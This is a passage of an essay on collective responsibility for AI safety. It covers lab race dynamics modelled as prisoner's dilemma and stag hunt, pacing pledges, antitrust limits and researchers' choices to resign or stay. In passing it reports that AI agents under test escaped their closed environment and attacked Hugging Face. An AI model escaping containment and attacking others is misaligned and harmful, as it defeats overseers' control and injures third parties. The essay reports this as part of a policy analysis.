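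If a government can and will regulate labs well, researchers may owe it honest information and little else. If not, they may have to help it do so, which fits Kahn's view that the purpose of organising is to have effective governing agents. A body of researchers would have a better claim to decide what its own members work on than what everyone else may build.

A new body might also make matters worse. Björnsson points out that decision procedures can be slow, and some in parliaments take years. He describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain and save a swimmer without ever committing to a procedure. If they had stopped to elect a leader, the swimmer might have drowned. An AI safety body could delay steps that its members would otherwise have taken at once, or a lab could use the body's approval to reassure the public about a dangerous model.

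Members can leave a body that goes wrong, but the freedom to leave also makes it easier for them to escape its demands. Wringe worries that a duty which disappears when you refuse to perform it isn't much of a duty. Collins replies that people who leave may still have ordinary individual duties, such as rejoining or putting pressure on the group from outside. That seems right, though an association is still weakened when its most useful members resign.

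These dangers count against badly designed bodies more than against organising itself. The 2013 duty is to work towards a group that can reliably deal with the problem, so a founder does not fulfil it by creating an association that she expects the labs to take over. She could begin with a committee that keeps a list of known faults in monitoring tools, and whose rules dissolve it after two years unless the members vote to continue.

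## What rival labs owe together

A committee of researchers can keep a list of faulty monitoring tools, but only a lab can hold back its own model. If the field will slow down only when several labs hold back together, the question of whether an unorganised group can have duties arises again, this time about companies instead of individuals. Each lab can have duties as an organised group, but the labs together have no procedure for making decisions.

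### When the members are companies

In some ways, AI companies are better placed to coordinate than strangers in a subway car. There are only a few leading labs, their chief executives can call one another, and each lab can publish its policies and sign contracts. Schwenkenbecher's conditions for a joint duty might therefore hold for five labs, since each could find out what the other four intend.

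In other ways, labs are worse placed than the passengers. A lab that delays a release may lose customers, engineers and investors to a rival that doesn't, whereas a passenger loses nothing if someone else reaches the attacker first. Labs also keep secret much of what their rivals would need to see before trusting them. And the law restricts what competitors may agree about their products, while passengers may agree on almost any rescue plan.

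Two rival labs may each want to win and still both prefer a race in which everyone tests properly. Whether they will test properly depends on what each stands to gain by testing less thoroughly.

### Two games

Suppose two labs must each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to be careful or to race. A careful lab tests its model until it is satisfied, and a racing lab cuts testing short to release sooner. The made-up numbers below show how good each outcome is for your lab by its own standards. The other lab faces the same numbers.

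| Game | Your lab's choice | If the other lab is careful | If the other lab races |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Careful | 3 | 0 |
| First | Race | 4 | 1 |
| Second | Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Second | Race | 3 | 2 |

In the first game, a prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by racing, whatever the other lab does. If the other lab is careful, a lab gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If the other lab races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Both labs therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

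A promise to be careful does not help, because each lab gains by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it. The labs need enforcement. Suppose a lab that races receives a penalty of 2. Racing alone then brings 2, which is less than the 3 from being careful when the other lab is too. Racing alongside the other lab brings −1, which is less than the 0 from being careful while the other races. But this assumes that every lab that races is caught. Without the penalty, racing is worth exactly 1 more than being careful, so if an inspector catches fewer than half of the labs that race, the expected penalty is below 1 and each lab still does better by racing.

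The second game is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A lab gets 4 if both labs are careful, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it is careful alone. A lab that trusts its rival to be careful has no reason to race, but a lab that doesn't may race to avoid getting 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other lab is careful. Being careful is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so being careful is better when *p* is above 2/3. A lab that puts the probability at 60 per cent will race (2.6 against 2.4), and one that puts it at 70 per cent will be careful (2.8 against 2.7).

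Here assurance is enough, because if both labs promise to be careful and believe each other, neither gains by breaking its word. They may need only a meeting, a published policy and some way of checking that promises are kept, so a lab that refuses to help set these up has little excuse. In the first game, the same meeting would achieve nothing unless it led to a body that could punish a lab for racing. Labs may be unable to create such a body themselves, so they more likely owe help in getting a government to create one.

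The numbers in both games represent what a lab wants, not what it morally must do, and a lab can be careful even when racing would suit it better. If a lab cared enough about the people its model might harm to value racing 2 points less, it would be careful in the first game without any fine. It would still have reason to want enforcement, since its rival may not care as much.

### What makes cooperation easier

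*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), an early statement of this problem, describes a race in which the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. One company cuts its spending on safety to get ahead, and the others do the same to keep up. They may all end up in the same positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems.

Drug companies, like AI labs, gain by reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and her co-authors think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures are weaker for AI because buyers and regulators can't easily tell how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

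Askell and colleagues identify five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, meaning a higher *p*. The other four change what the outcomes are worth. Changing any of these by a single point in the second game lowers the confidence a lab needs from 2/3 to 1/2:

| Factor | Change in the second game | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Being careful together brings 5 instead of 4 | Customers pay more for safe products |
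| Low exposure | Being careful alone brings 1 instead of 0 | Customers stay with a lab that delays |
| Low advantage | Racing alone brings 2 instead of 3 | A regulator fines the lab that cut corners |
| Shared downside | Racing together brings 1 instead of 2 | Accidents turn the public against every lab |

The same factors can turn the first game into something like the second. If being careful together brought 5 instead of 3 in the first game, a lab would do better to be careful whenever it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same. Besides signing an agreement, a lab can therefore help by publishing its safety methods, which makes being careful easier for everyone, or by supporting liability rules that make racing less profitable.

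Labs also have more reason to be careful when the game is repeated. If each lab stops being careful once the other has raced, a lab that races in the first round gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later one. But a lab that expects to gain an unbeatable lead has no later rounds to worry about. Askell and her co-authors make the related point that very rapid progress would make the problem more like a game played once.

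They acknowledge that their analysis assumes being first is at least moderately valuable, which may be false. They also note that real companies can be more or less careful, may cut corners without meaning to, and may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping its word.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, seems to think that a lab benefits from being careful whatever its rivals do. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports his view that labs already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, since nobody will buy a dangerous product. That is plausible for faults a customer would notice, such as an assistant that deletes files, but much less so for a model that serves its customers well and helps a few of them attack someone else.

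For some safety work, though, cooperation and competition may not conflict. In the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call research on managing AI's risks an "area of mutual interest" among competitors, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. They think labs can share much of it while losing little or no competitive advantage. If so, a lab that keeps a useful testing method to itself can't justify doing so by saying that competition forced it to.

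A game between labs also leaves out everyone else. Two shops in a price war are in the first game, since both would earn more if both kept their prices high, but their failure to cooperate benefits their customers. So even if all the labs would prefer a slower race, they ought to arrange one only if it would also be good for people outside the labs.

### Promises and pauses

Labs have made several promises about what they would do in a race. In 2018, OpenAI said that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The promise addressed the danger of racing a close rival, but it left OpenAI to decide whether the rival was safety-conscious and how close was close enough.

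Anthropic once pledged to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to what its models can do. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In terms of the games, Anthropic no longer accepts the risk of being careful alone. The change also gives other labs less reason to expect Anthropic to be careful when the race is close.

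In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), slowed its wider development and paused work on its next model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had also paused training of its latest models. Both times, OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But it was responding to failures in its own systems, so the pauses show that a lab can stop when it has lost control of something, and are weaker evidence about whether it would stop for the sake of the field.

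On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive asked for something broader. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he says has made progress much faster since the summer. The other is the Hugging Face attack, which he thinks a more capable group of agents could have turned into a catastrophe. He proposes three steps:

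1. Each leading lab gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of an employee.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. What Amodei calls embedded evaluators would check whether a lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Some regulators already place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.

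Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company would do the same. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops leading models, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Three rivals had now endorsed pacing, but they had not agreed on what it meant. A lab that kept training models but stopped releasing them might satisfy Musk but would not satisfy Amodei.

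On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The signatories can't enforce it, because it is voluntary. It could provide some assurance if the auditors' findings reached the other labs, but it would not stop a lab that gains by racing no matter what the others do. Like an open letter, the accord also gives its signatories no way to decide together what to do next.

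Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

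These are real steps, but outsiders can't easily judge how large they are. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because its share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and false statements there carry legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay. Its delay did not make Google wait either. Google had released four new models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

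Embedded evaluators could make such delays easier to believe by confirming when training was due to start, when it did start and what the staff did in between. But the commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that labs are not giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators might also hesitate to report a lab if they stood to lose a large contract. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* states that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

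Even an evaluator with full access and secure funding could only tell the other labs whether the lab it evaluated was keeping its word. That might be all they need in the second game. In the first game, they would learn that a lab was racing but still be unable to stop it.

### "We would stop if the others did"

A lab that won't stop alone often says that it would stop if the others did. With this excuse, the lab claims both that stopping alone is pointless or too demanding and that it would in fact stop alongside the others.

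A lab has no duty to slow the field by itself if a rival would release an equally capable model a few weeks later anyway. One lab's pause would do little to slow the field in that case, and it might make things worse if the rival were less careful.

The claim that rivals will go ahead anyway is a weaker excuse for what a lab does with its own model. If a lab finds that its new model can break into hospital computers, the fact that a rival will sell a similar one next month does not justify selling it today. Waiting would protect the hospitals that criminals would otherwise use the model to attack this month. Because the lab can prevent this harm by pausing alone, its duty to wait does not depend on what its rivals do.

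A lab may be right that stopping alone for two years would set it too far back, and still owe a six-week delay if its model needs six more weeks of testing. A lab with a four-month lead can wait for part of that time without falling behind. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

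A lab in the first game that looks only at its own payoffs can't honestly make the second claim, that it would stop if the others did, because it would do better to race once the other lab is careful. So a lab that makes this claim sincerely is either in the second game or cares about something besides winning. In either case, it keeps going because it doubts that the others will stop.

The lab can reduce that doubt by telling the others which labs would have to stop, what would count as stopping, how long the pause would last and what evidence it would accept. It can also let inspectors in before any other lab does and avoid contracts that would make stopping impossible. It can do all this without waiting for a rival to move first, and it gives up far less than it would by stopping alone. A lab with this excuse therefore still has a duty to seek agreement. Without that duty, every lab could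 sincerely hold the same conditional policy while they all kept racing, just as the ten people around the beam all stood still.

A lab should also set terms that its rivals could meet. Suppose each of four rivals has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to a pause, independently of the others. If a pledge requires all four to agree, it has a 41 per cent chance of taking effect. If three are enough, the chance is 82 per cent. Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival did the same, as one that Anthropic would never have to keep. Sometimes one reckless lab could ruin a pause, and then a lab may reasonably require all its rivals to agree. But it should explain why it needs them all, because a lab gives up nothing by making a pledge on a condition that nobody expects to be met.

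Amodei's position differs somewhat from this excuse. In his November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason depends on what others do. thezvi would like him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would not, he is denying that a full stop is called for, and assurances from other labs would not change his mind. He does appear to want the others to join him in slowing down.

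If the other labs clearly refuse to agree, a lab need not keep asking them indefinitely, but it may still have a duty to ask a government to bind them all. Even when its domestic rivals agree, a lab can cite foreign rivals as a reason not to slow down, and governments are harder to persuade than labs. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the proposed slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI.

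How much this matters depends on how long the slowdown would be. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. If so, American labs could agree to wait three months without losing their lead. But in his September essay he hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work, which is longer than the lead he describes. Unless export controls on chips lengthen that lead, labs that share his fear of falling behind China could not agree among themselves to wait that long.

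### What competition law allows

Competition law generally requires rivals to compete, so a duty to seek agreement can get labs into legal trouble. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits "every contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Holland & Knight explain that the Supreme Court has long read this as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints, which courts identify in two ways. They treat some agreements as illegal per se, without examining their actual effects. Price fixing is the standard example, and an agreement whose only purpose is to limit output is another. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

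An agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like an agreement to limit output. If a court saw it only as that, Holland & Knight doubt that any safety justification would save it. They contrast labs that promise to slow down together with labs that invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables. Courts would view the second arrangement very differently, even if both led to later releases.

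Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google in September, claiming that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together. The lawsuit does not show that the companies agreed, and chief executives who praise an essay may each still be deciding alone. But a lab that makes its intentions clear enough to reassure its rivals also gives a court more reason to suspect an agreement.

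Amodei suggests that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, disagrees, saying that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that they needed no waiver to discuss it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Both may be right, because labs may need a waiver to agree on when to release their next models but not to share what they have learned about a dangerous fault.

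American officials have drawn a similar line. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause legal problems, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. This covers the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not prices, output or strategic plans. A warning that a monitoring tool is faulty would fit this model well, but an agreement on the pace of development might not. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has invited labs to bring their concerns to him, and the department has a review process for companies that want more certainty about a planned collaboration.

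The European Commission has also punished companies for agreeing to do too little. According to Clubic, it fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Labs could make the same mistake with a common safety standard. If they agree that every model must pass ten tests, each lab should still be free to run twenty and advertise that it does.

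Antitrust law gives labs only a limited excuse for not cooperating on safety. It may prevent them from agreeing on a timetable, but they can still warn one another of dangers and do safety research together, and each can decide on its own to delay a model. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. A lab that has never asked officials what it may do has little basis for saying that the law stopped it.

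The legal difficulty is greatest in the first game, where the labs would need to punish anyone who raced, because rivals who punish a company for releasing a product early act much like a cartel. Even in the second game, the most useful assurance might be a rival's release plans, which competitors should not exchange. An outside evaluator or a government agency could help with both problems by checking each lab separately and telling the others only whether it had met the standard.

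### Asking the state to bind everyone

A law could slow every lab in a country without any agreement between them, and could punish those that raced. But such a law may also protect the labs that ask for it from competition. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that a request for regulation together with an antitrust exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious". Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains that a rule Anthropic imposes on itself is a burden, but can become an advantage once the state extends it to rivals that had not chosen it. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

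These critics have good reason to examine the proposals closely, but a rule is not bad just because a lab benefits from it. A careful company may gain from a ban on dangerous products because it does not sell any. We can ask whether the rule would still restrain the lab that proposed it, whether a small company with a safe model could comply, and whether anyone outside the industry had real influence over it. A waiting period that applies only to the most capable models would be easier on such a small company than an expensive licence for every developer.

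Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until 2025, doubts that labs should have a special role. Her *Slippery slop* argues that laws on product liability, negligence and consumer protection already apply to AI companies, and that Congress should add mandatory testing and independent supervision. If enforced, these laws would partly serve as the penalty in the first game, because a lab that raced and hurt people would have to pay. They would help less with harm that is too large for any company to pay for or that nobody could trace to a particular lab.

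Congress may soon be more receptive to a common rule. Legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027 and that their leaders want a bill, though the White House may resist. Labs that say they need a common rule will then have a chance to help create one. They can give legislators test results and incident reports, including embarrassing ones, and explain what they would lose from a delay. A lab that publicly asks for a limit on the pace of development while its lobbyists work to weaken the bill would break its duty to seek agreement, even if it sincerely would have stopped had the others done so.

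## What each researcher owes while no such body exists

A law that binds every lab may take years, and researchers have not yet formed a body that could decide for them. Until one of these exists, people at the labs have to decide for themselves. Jacob Coxon did so on 7 September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a long social media post. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. In his view, Anthropic's staff had, but they were racing anyway because they did not trust any rival to be as careful.

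A worried researcher might have several duties, the most drastic of which is to resign. She can fulfil each of them alone, even if nobody has responded to her efforts to form an association.

### From asking questions to resigning

A researcher should at least stay informed. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in response to Coxon that people at AI developers are more concerned the more senior they are. A junior engineer can therefore learn something just by asking senior colleagues what worries them.

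She can also let others know that she would act if they did. More than 1,200 lab employees signalled something like this in July by signing a letter that asked the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. (He is the commentator who publishes as thezvi.)

Raising concerns inside the lab takes more courage, but managers have a reason to listen. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that labs fear their staff will start to see them as villains, which would make it harder to keep and hire people. Staff can raise concerns about a lab's political activity as well as its models. Wiblin reports that Anthropic had quietly circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could halt training only by persuading a single court in Washington, and any order would expire after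 45 days. Even an engineer who never works on policy could ask why a company that presents itself as more careful than its competitors wants to make it so hard for the government to stop it.

A researcher can refuse particular work, such as signing a safety report she believes is false. For some people, refusing the work means resigning. Zvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Robert O'Callahan's team at Google was working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, but he thought AI was already progressing too fast. There was little he could refuse except the job itself, so he quit.

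Warning the public can be harder than resigning for a researcher who wants to stay, even though she keeps her salary. Zvi says that labs discourage current employees from discussing the risk of extinction, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. But Marks and Evan Hubinger publicly confirmed some of Coxon's claims while still working at Anthropic, where Hubinger leads the work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want them to). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

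Researchers who speak publicly don't all owe the same message. In *safety researchers should take public stance*, a discussion of what lab employees should do, one participant declines to call for a ban on superintelligence, thinking that governments are unlikely to adopt one or carry it out well and that alignment is not hopeless. Someone with these views has no duty to call for a ban she considers a mistake. If she speaks, she owes people her honest opinion, including how dangerous she thinks the work is.

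How much a researcher must do depends on what is at stake, what she would have to give up to act, and whether acting could help. If she learns that a model due for release the next day can break into hospital computers, she should act immediately. A few conversations may be all she owes for now if she has only a general worry about the pace of progress.

### Working out her share

Several researchers may owe something together, as the engineers with the faulty monitoring tool might. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, points out that this alone does not tell us what each of them owes. If ten guests together have a claim to a birthday cake, it does not follow that each should get a tenth. That depends on the rule for dividing the cake, which could instead give hungrier guests bigger slices or use a lottery. Dividing a shared duty also requires a rule, which Schulz calls a distributive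 scheme.

Schulz's main example is a student climate society that has a duty to organise a protest. Its three members need to get permission from the authorities, run a social media campaign and paint a banner. There are six ways to assign these tasks if each member takes exactly one, and 27 if a member may take several. Any of these would produce a protest, but leaving everything to one student would be unfair. He complains that Collins never asks which workable set of roles a group ought to pick, and that Schwenkenbecher treats the fairness of the division as secondary.

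The choice can make a large difference. Suppose three researchers need 90 hours to retest a monitoring tool that all their labs use. Ana has 40 hours to spare this month, Ben 60 and Chloe 80. Ana wrote 60 per cent of the tool, Ben 30 per cent and Chloe 10 per cent.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 30 hours | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Shares by capacity | 20 hours | 30 hours | 40 hours |
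| Shares by contribution | 54 hours | 27 hours | 9 hours |

Equal shares are easy to agree on and to check, but they take three quarters of Ana's spare time and much less of Chloe's. Dividing by capacity takes half of everyone's spare time. Dividing by contribution fits the idea that people should fix what they helped to break, but Ana can't do 54 hours when she has 40. A sensible compromise would be to divide the work by capacity while the fault is dangerous and have Ana make it up to the others later.

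Inside a lab, people's jobs mostly settle in advance who does what. Schulz contrasts a lifeboat crew, whose members already know who steers, with bystanders who take the same boat and have to work it out. Researchers at different labs are like the bystanders, so each of them owes, among other things, a proposal for how to divide the work.

Now suppose they divide the work by capacity and Ben does nothing. The philosopher Liam Murphy argues that a duty to help others should not become more demanding because other people ignore it. On his view, Ana and Chloe can stop after their 20 and 40 hours, which leaves a third of the testing undone. In a passage that Schulz quotes, Schwenkenbecher suggests that the stakes matter. It may be acceptable to give less towards a colleague's leaving present when others aren't paying their fair share, but it seems less acceptable to refuse an unfair share when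 that puts someone's life at risk.

Schwenkenbecher seems right about cases like this one. If the tool protects hospitals from attack, Ana and Chloe should do Ben's 30 hours, because they have the time and the patients have done nothing to deserve the danger. Ana and Chloe can reasonably expect Ben to compensate them.

There must be some limit, though. If 1,000 researchers each owed two hours a month and only 100 contributed, those 100 would have to work 20 hours each to reach the same total. Extra effort also helps only where contributions add up. If one of the ten people needed to lift the beam stays away, the other nine gain nothing by lifting harder, and they would do better to look for a tenth.

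### "Someone else will do the work"

Anthropic can hire another researcher to do the work Coxon did. Many people at labs conclude from this that leaving would change nothing and that they therefore have no duty to leave.

They assume that what matters about a choice is the difference it makes. Even on that view, the difference is rarely zero. Suppose an engineer leaves a training team, her post stays empty for three months, and her replacement then works at 95 per cent of her speed. Over two years the lab loses about four months of her work: the three empty months, plus 5 per cent of the other 21. If the team has 100 equally productive members, the loss delays the team by little more than a day. If a safety researcher leaves instead and her replacement is less careful, her departure could do more harm than good.

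This calculation leaves out what other people do when they learn why she left. *a frontier ai company should shut down* similarly questions whether somebody else would build the same thing if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars announced that it was closing because its product was too dangerous. Investors, governments and the staff of rival labs would at least have a reason to think again. One engineer's resignation is a much weaker signal, but it can still reach people who would never have noticed her absence.

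Coxon's resignation offers some evidence of this. Zvi reports that Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, had planned to meet one member of Congress, but about six came and asked how much time was left and what to do. He also quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI had gained as much importance for voters in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. Zvi favours a slowdown and may be inclined to see the warnings working, and the Hugging Face attack had become public less than two months before Coxon resigned, so we can't tell how much of this Coxon caused. Amodei called for slower progress five days after the resignation, but did not give it as a reason. Anthropic did not stop, and by 19 November it had released another model and was selling its shares to the public, according to Zvi in *AI #195*.

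Suppose, however, that leaving really would change nothing. Schulz discusses a similar argument by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that one person's emissions make no difference to the climate, so no one has a duty to cut her own. Schulz replies that this duty does not depend on one person's effect. It rests on our collective duty to limit climate change and is each person's part in fulfilling it.

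His reply works only where people share a duty. Researchers across the field probably don't share one, but a lab can have a duty to hold back a dangerous model. Its engineers can then have parts to play in fulfilling that duty, even if the lab could quickly replace any of them.

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz raises an objection that does not depend on a shared duty. He holds that a person is accountable for the harm a group does if she intentionally takes part in what it is doing, whether or not her part makes a difference. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many crews took part that the fires would have been much the same without any one crew, yet each set out to help destroy the city. Kutz does not think everyone who takes part is equally accountable, but he does not excuse anyone just because enough others took part to cause the harm.

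Schulz cites Kutz, among others, for the related point that sharing work does not reduce each person's blame in proportion. For example, Debbie, an experienced blackmailer who could carry out a plot alone, does not halve her blame by sharing the work equally with Emma.

If Kutz is right, an engineer who signs a false safety report has taken part in deceiving people even if a colleague would have signed it an hour later. It is less clear what his view implies about ordinary work at a lab. Someone who believes her lab makes a catastrophe less likely will deny that she is taking part in anything harmful. A safety researcher wants her lab's model to be safe, but her work may also help the lab sell it. A person who thinks only about complicity might leave to avoid it, although a careless successor will then let more people get hurt.

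Both views seem to capture part of what matters. Kutz explains why anyone who helps build a dangerous system needs a good reason, and "they would only hire somebody else" is not good enough. A researcher would have a better reason if her presence made a difference, for example if she caught faults that her replacement would miss.

### Should worried people stop or stay?

In autumn 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander argued against a position he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to Alexander's description, quoted by Zvi, who opposes him, SURA holds that companies that take alignment seriously must stop on their own, whether or not the race would continue without them. It also holds that employees who take alignment seriously should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its rivals, and that countries should ban or heavily restrict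 AI progress without waiting for others.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause arranged among the companies most concerned about alignment. But he doubts that the global pause, which he calls Plan A, will happen, and he thinks a large part of our chance of survival comes from a fallback called Plan C.

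*Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) describes Plan C, in which the companies that take alignment seriously race to get as far ahead of the others as possible. When AI is about to become extremely dangerous, they pause together and use their lead to make one system safe. They release it just before the less careful companies catch up. The plan requires worried and capable people at the leading labs, so Alexander thinks telling them all to quit would ruin it.

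He therefore expects a continued race to be dangerous but far from hopeless. He puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent, and he thinks a really good version of Plan C would work at least 90 per cent of the time. The hope is that researchers can keep patching problems until AI systems can take over alignment research.

Zvi agrees that a global pause would be best, that it may not happen, and that people should prepare for its failure. He is also unsure how hard alignment will be. But he thinks the fallback could fail too, because patching may not work, the labs may do it badly, or they may build an aligned AI but have no good plan for what it should do. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Alexander that he found it "extremely wild" to expect a lead of six to 12 months to be enough.

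They also disagree about what resignations do. Zvi thinks people who quit and raise the alarm make a pause more likely, and that in moderation this may even help Plan C. He also thinks it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, unless one has a very good reason. He is appalled by Alexander's comparison between working at a lab and using its products. Kutz's view helps explain how working at a lab differs from using its products, because an engineer intends to help build the system, while a subscriber usually only wants help with tasks such as email.

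A hypothetical example shows how much depends on these expectations. Suppose a global pause would end well 95 per cent of the time, and a wave of resignations would raise the chance of a pause from 10 to 15 per cent.

| Belief about Plan C | Chance that the race ends well, before and after the resignations | Overall chance of a good outcome, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| It is promising, and resignations weaken it | 75%, then 70% | 77%, then 73.8% |
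| It is promising, and resignations do not weaken it | 75%, then 75% | 77%, then 78% |
| It is nearly hopeless, and resignations weaken it | 10%, then 9% | 18.5%, then 21.9% |

The objection that resignations backfire holds only for someone who thinks, as Alexander does, that Plan C is promising and that resignations would weaken it. A severe pessimist should welcome resignations even if they do some damage, because she expects so little from the race anyway. Zvi is not that pessimistic, so much of his case depends on whether careful labs become worse when worried people leave, and there is little evidence either way.

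A lab also has options between stopping for good and racing. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacks a weak version of his opponents' view. A lab could stop its capability research on terms that suit its own teams, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. It would keep most of the people Plan C needs. Irving also doubts that labs would find it easier to promise to pause if others do, since they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

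Vitalik objects to Plan C for a different reason. He thinks it is much the same as openly trying to dominate the world through AI, because in both cases people decide that they are the good ones and must get there first. He prefers to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a principle he learned from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. Plan C does badly by this standard, since every lab and country that trusts itself more than its rivals has the same reason to race. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), but a Chinese official could make the same argument about America.

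Alexander answers, in the passage Pace quotes, that he favours bargaining and would try it first. He accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, which is a large concession because Plan C without a pause is just a race.

Neither side gives every employee the same advice. Alexander's argument supports staying at a careful lab, but it gives little justification to an engineer who speeds up a lab she considers careless. Zvi accepts that extreme forms of SURA could do harm.

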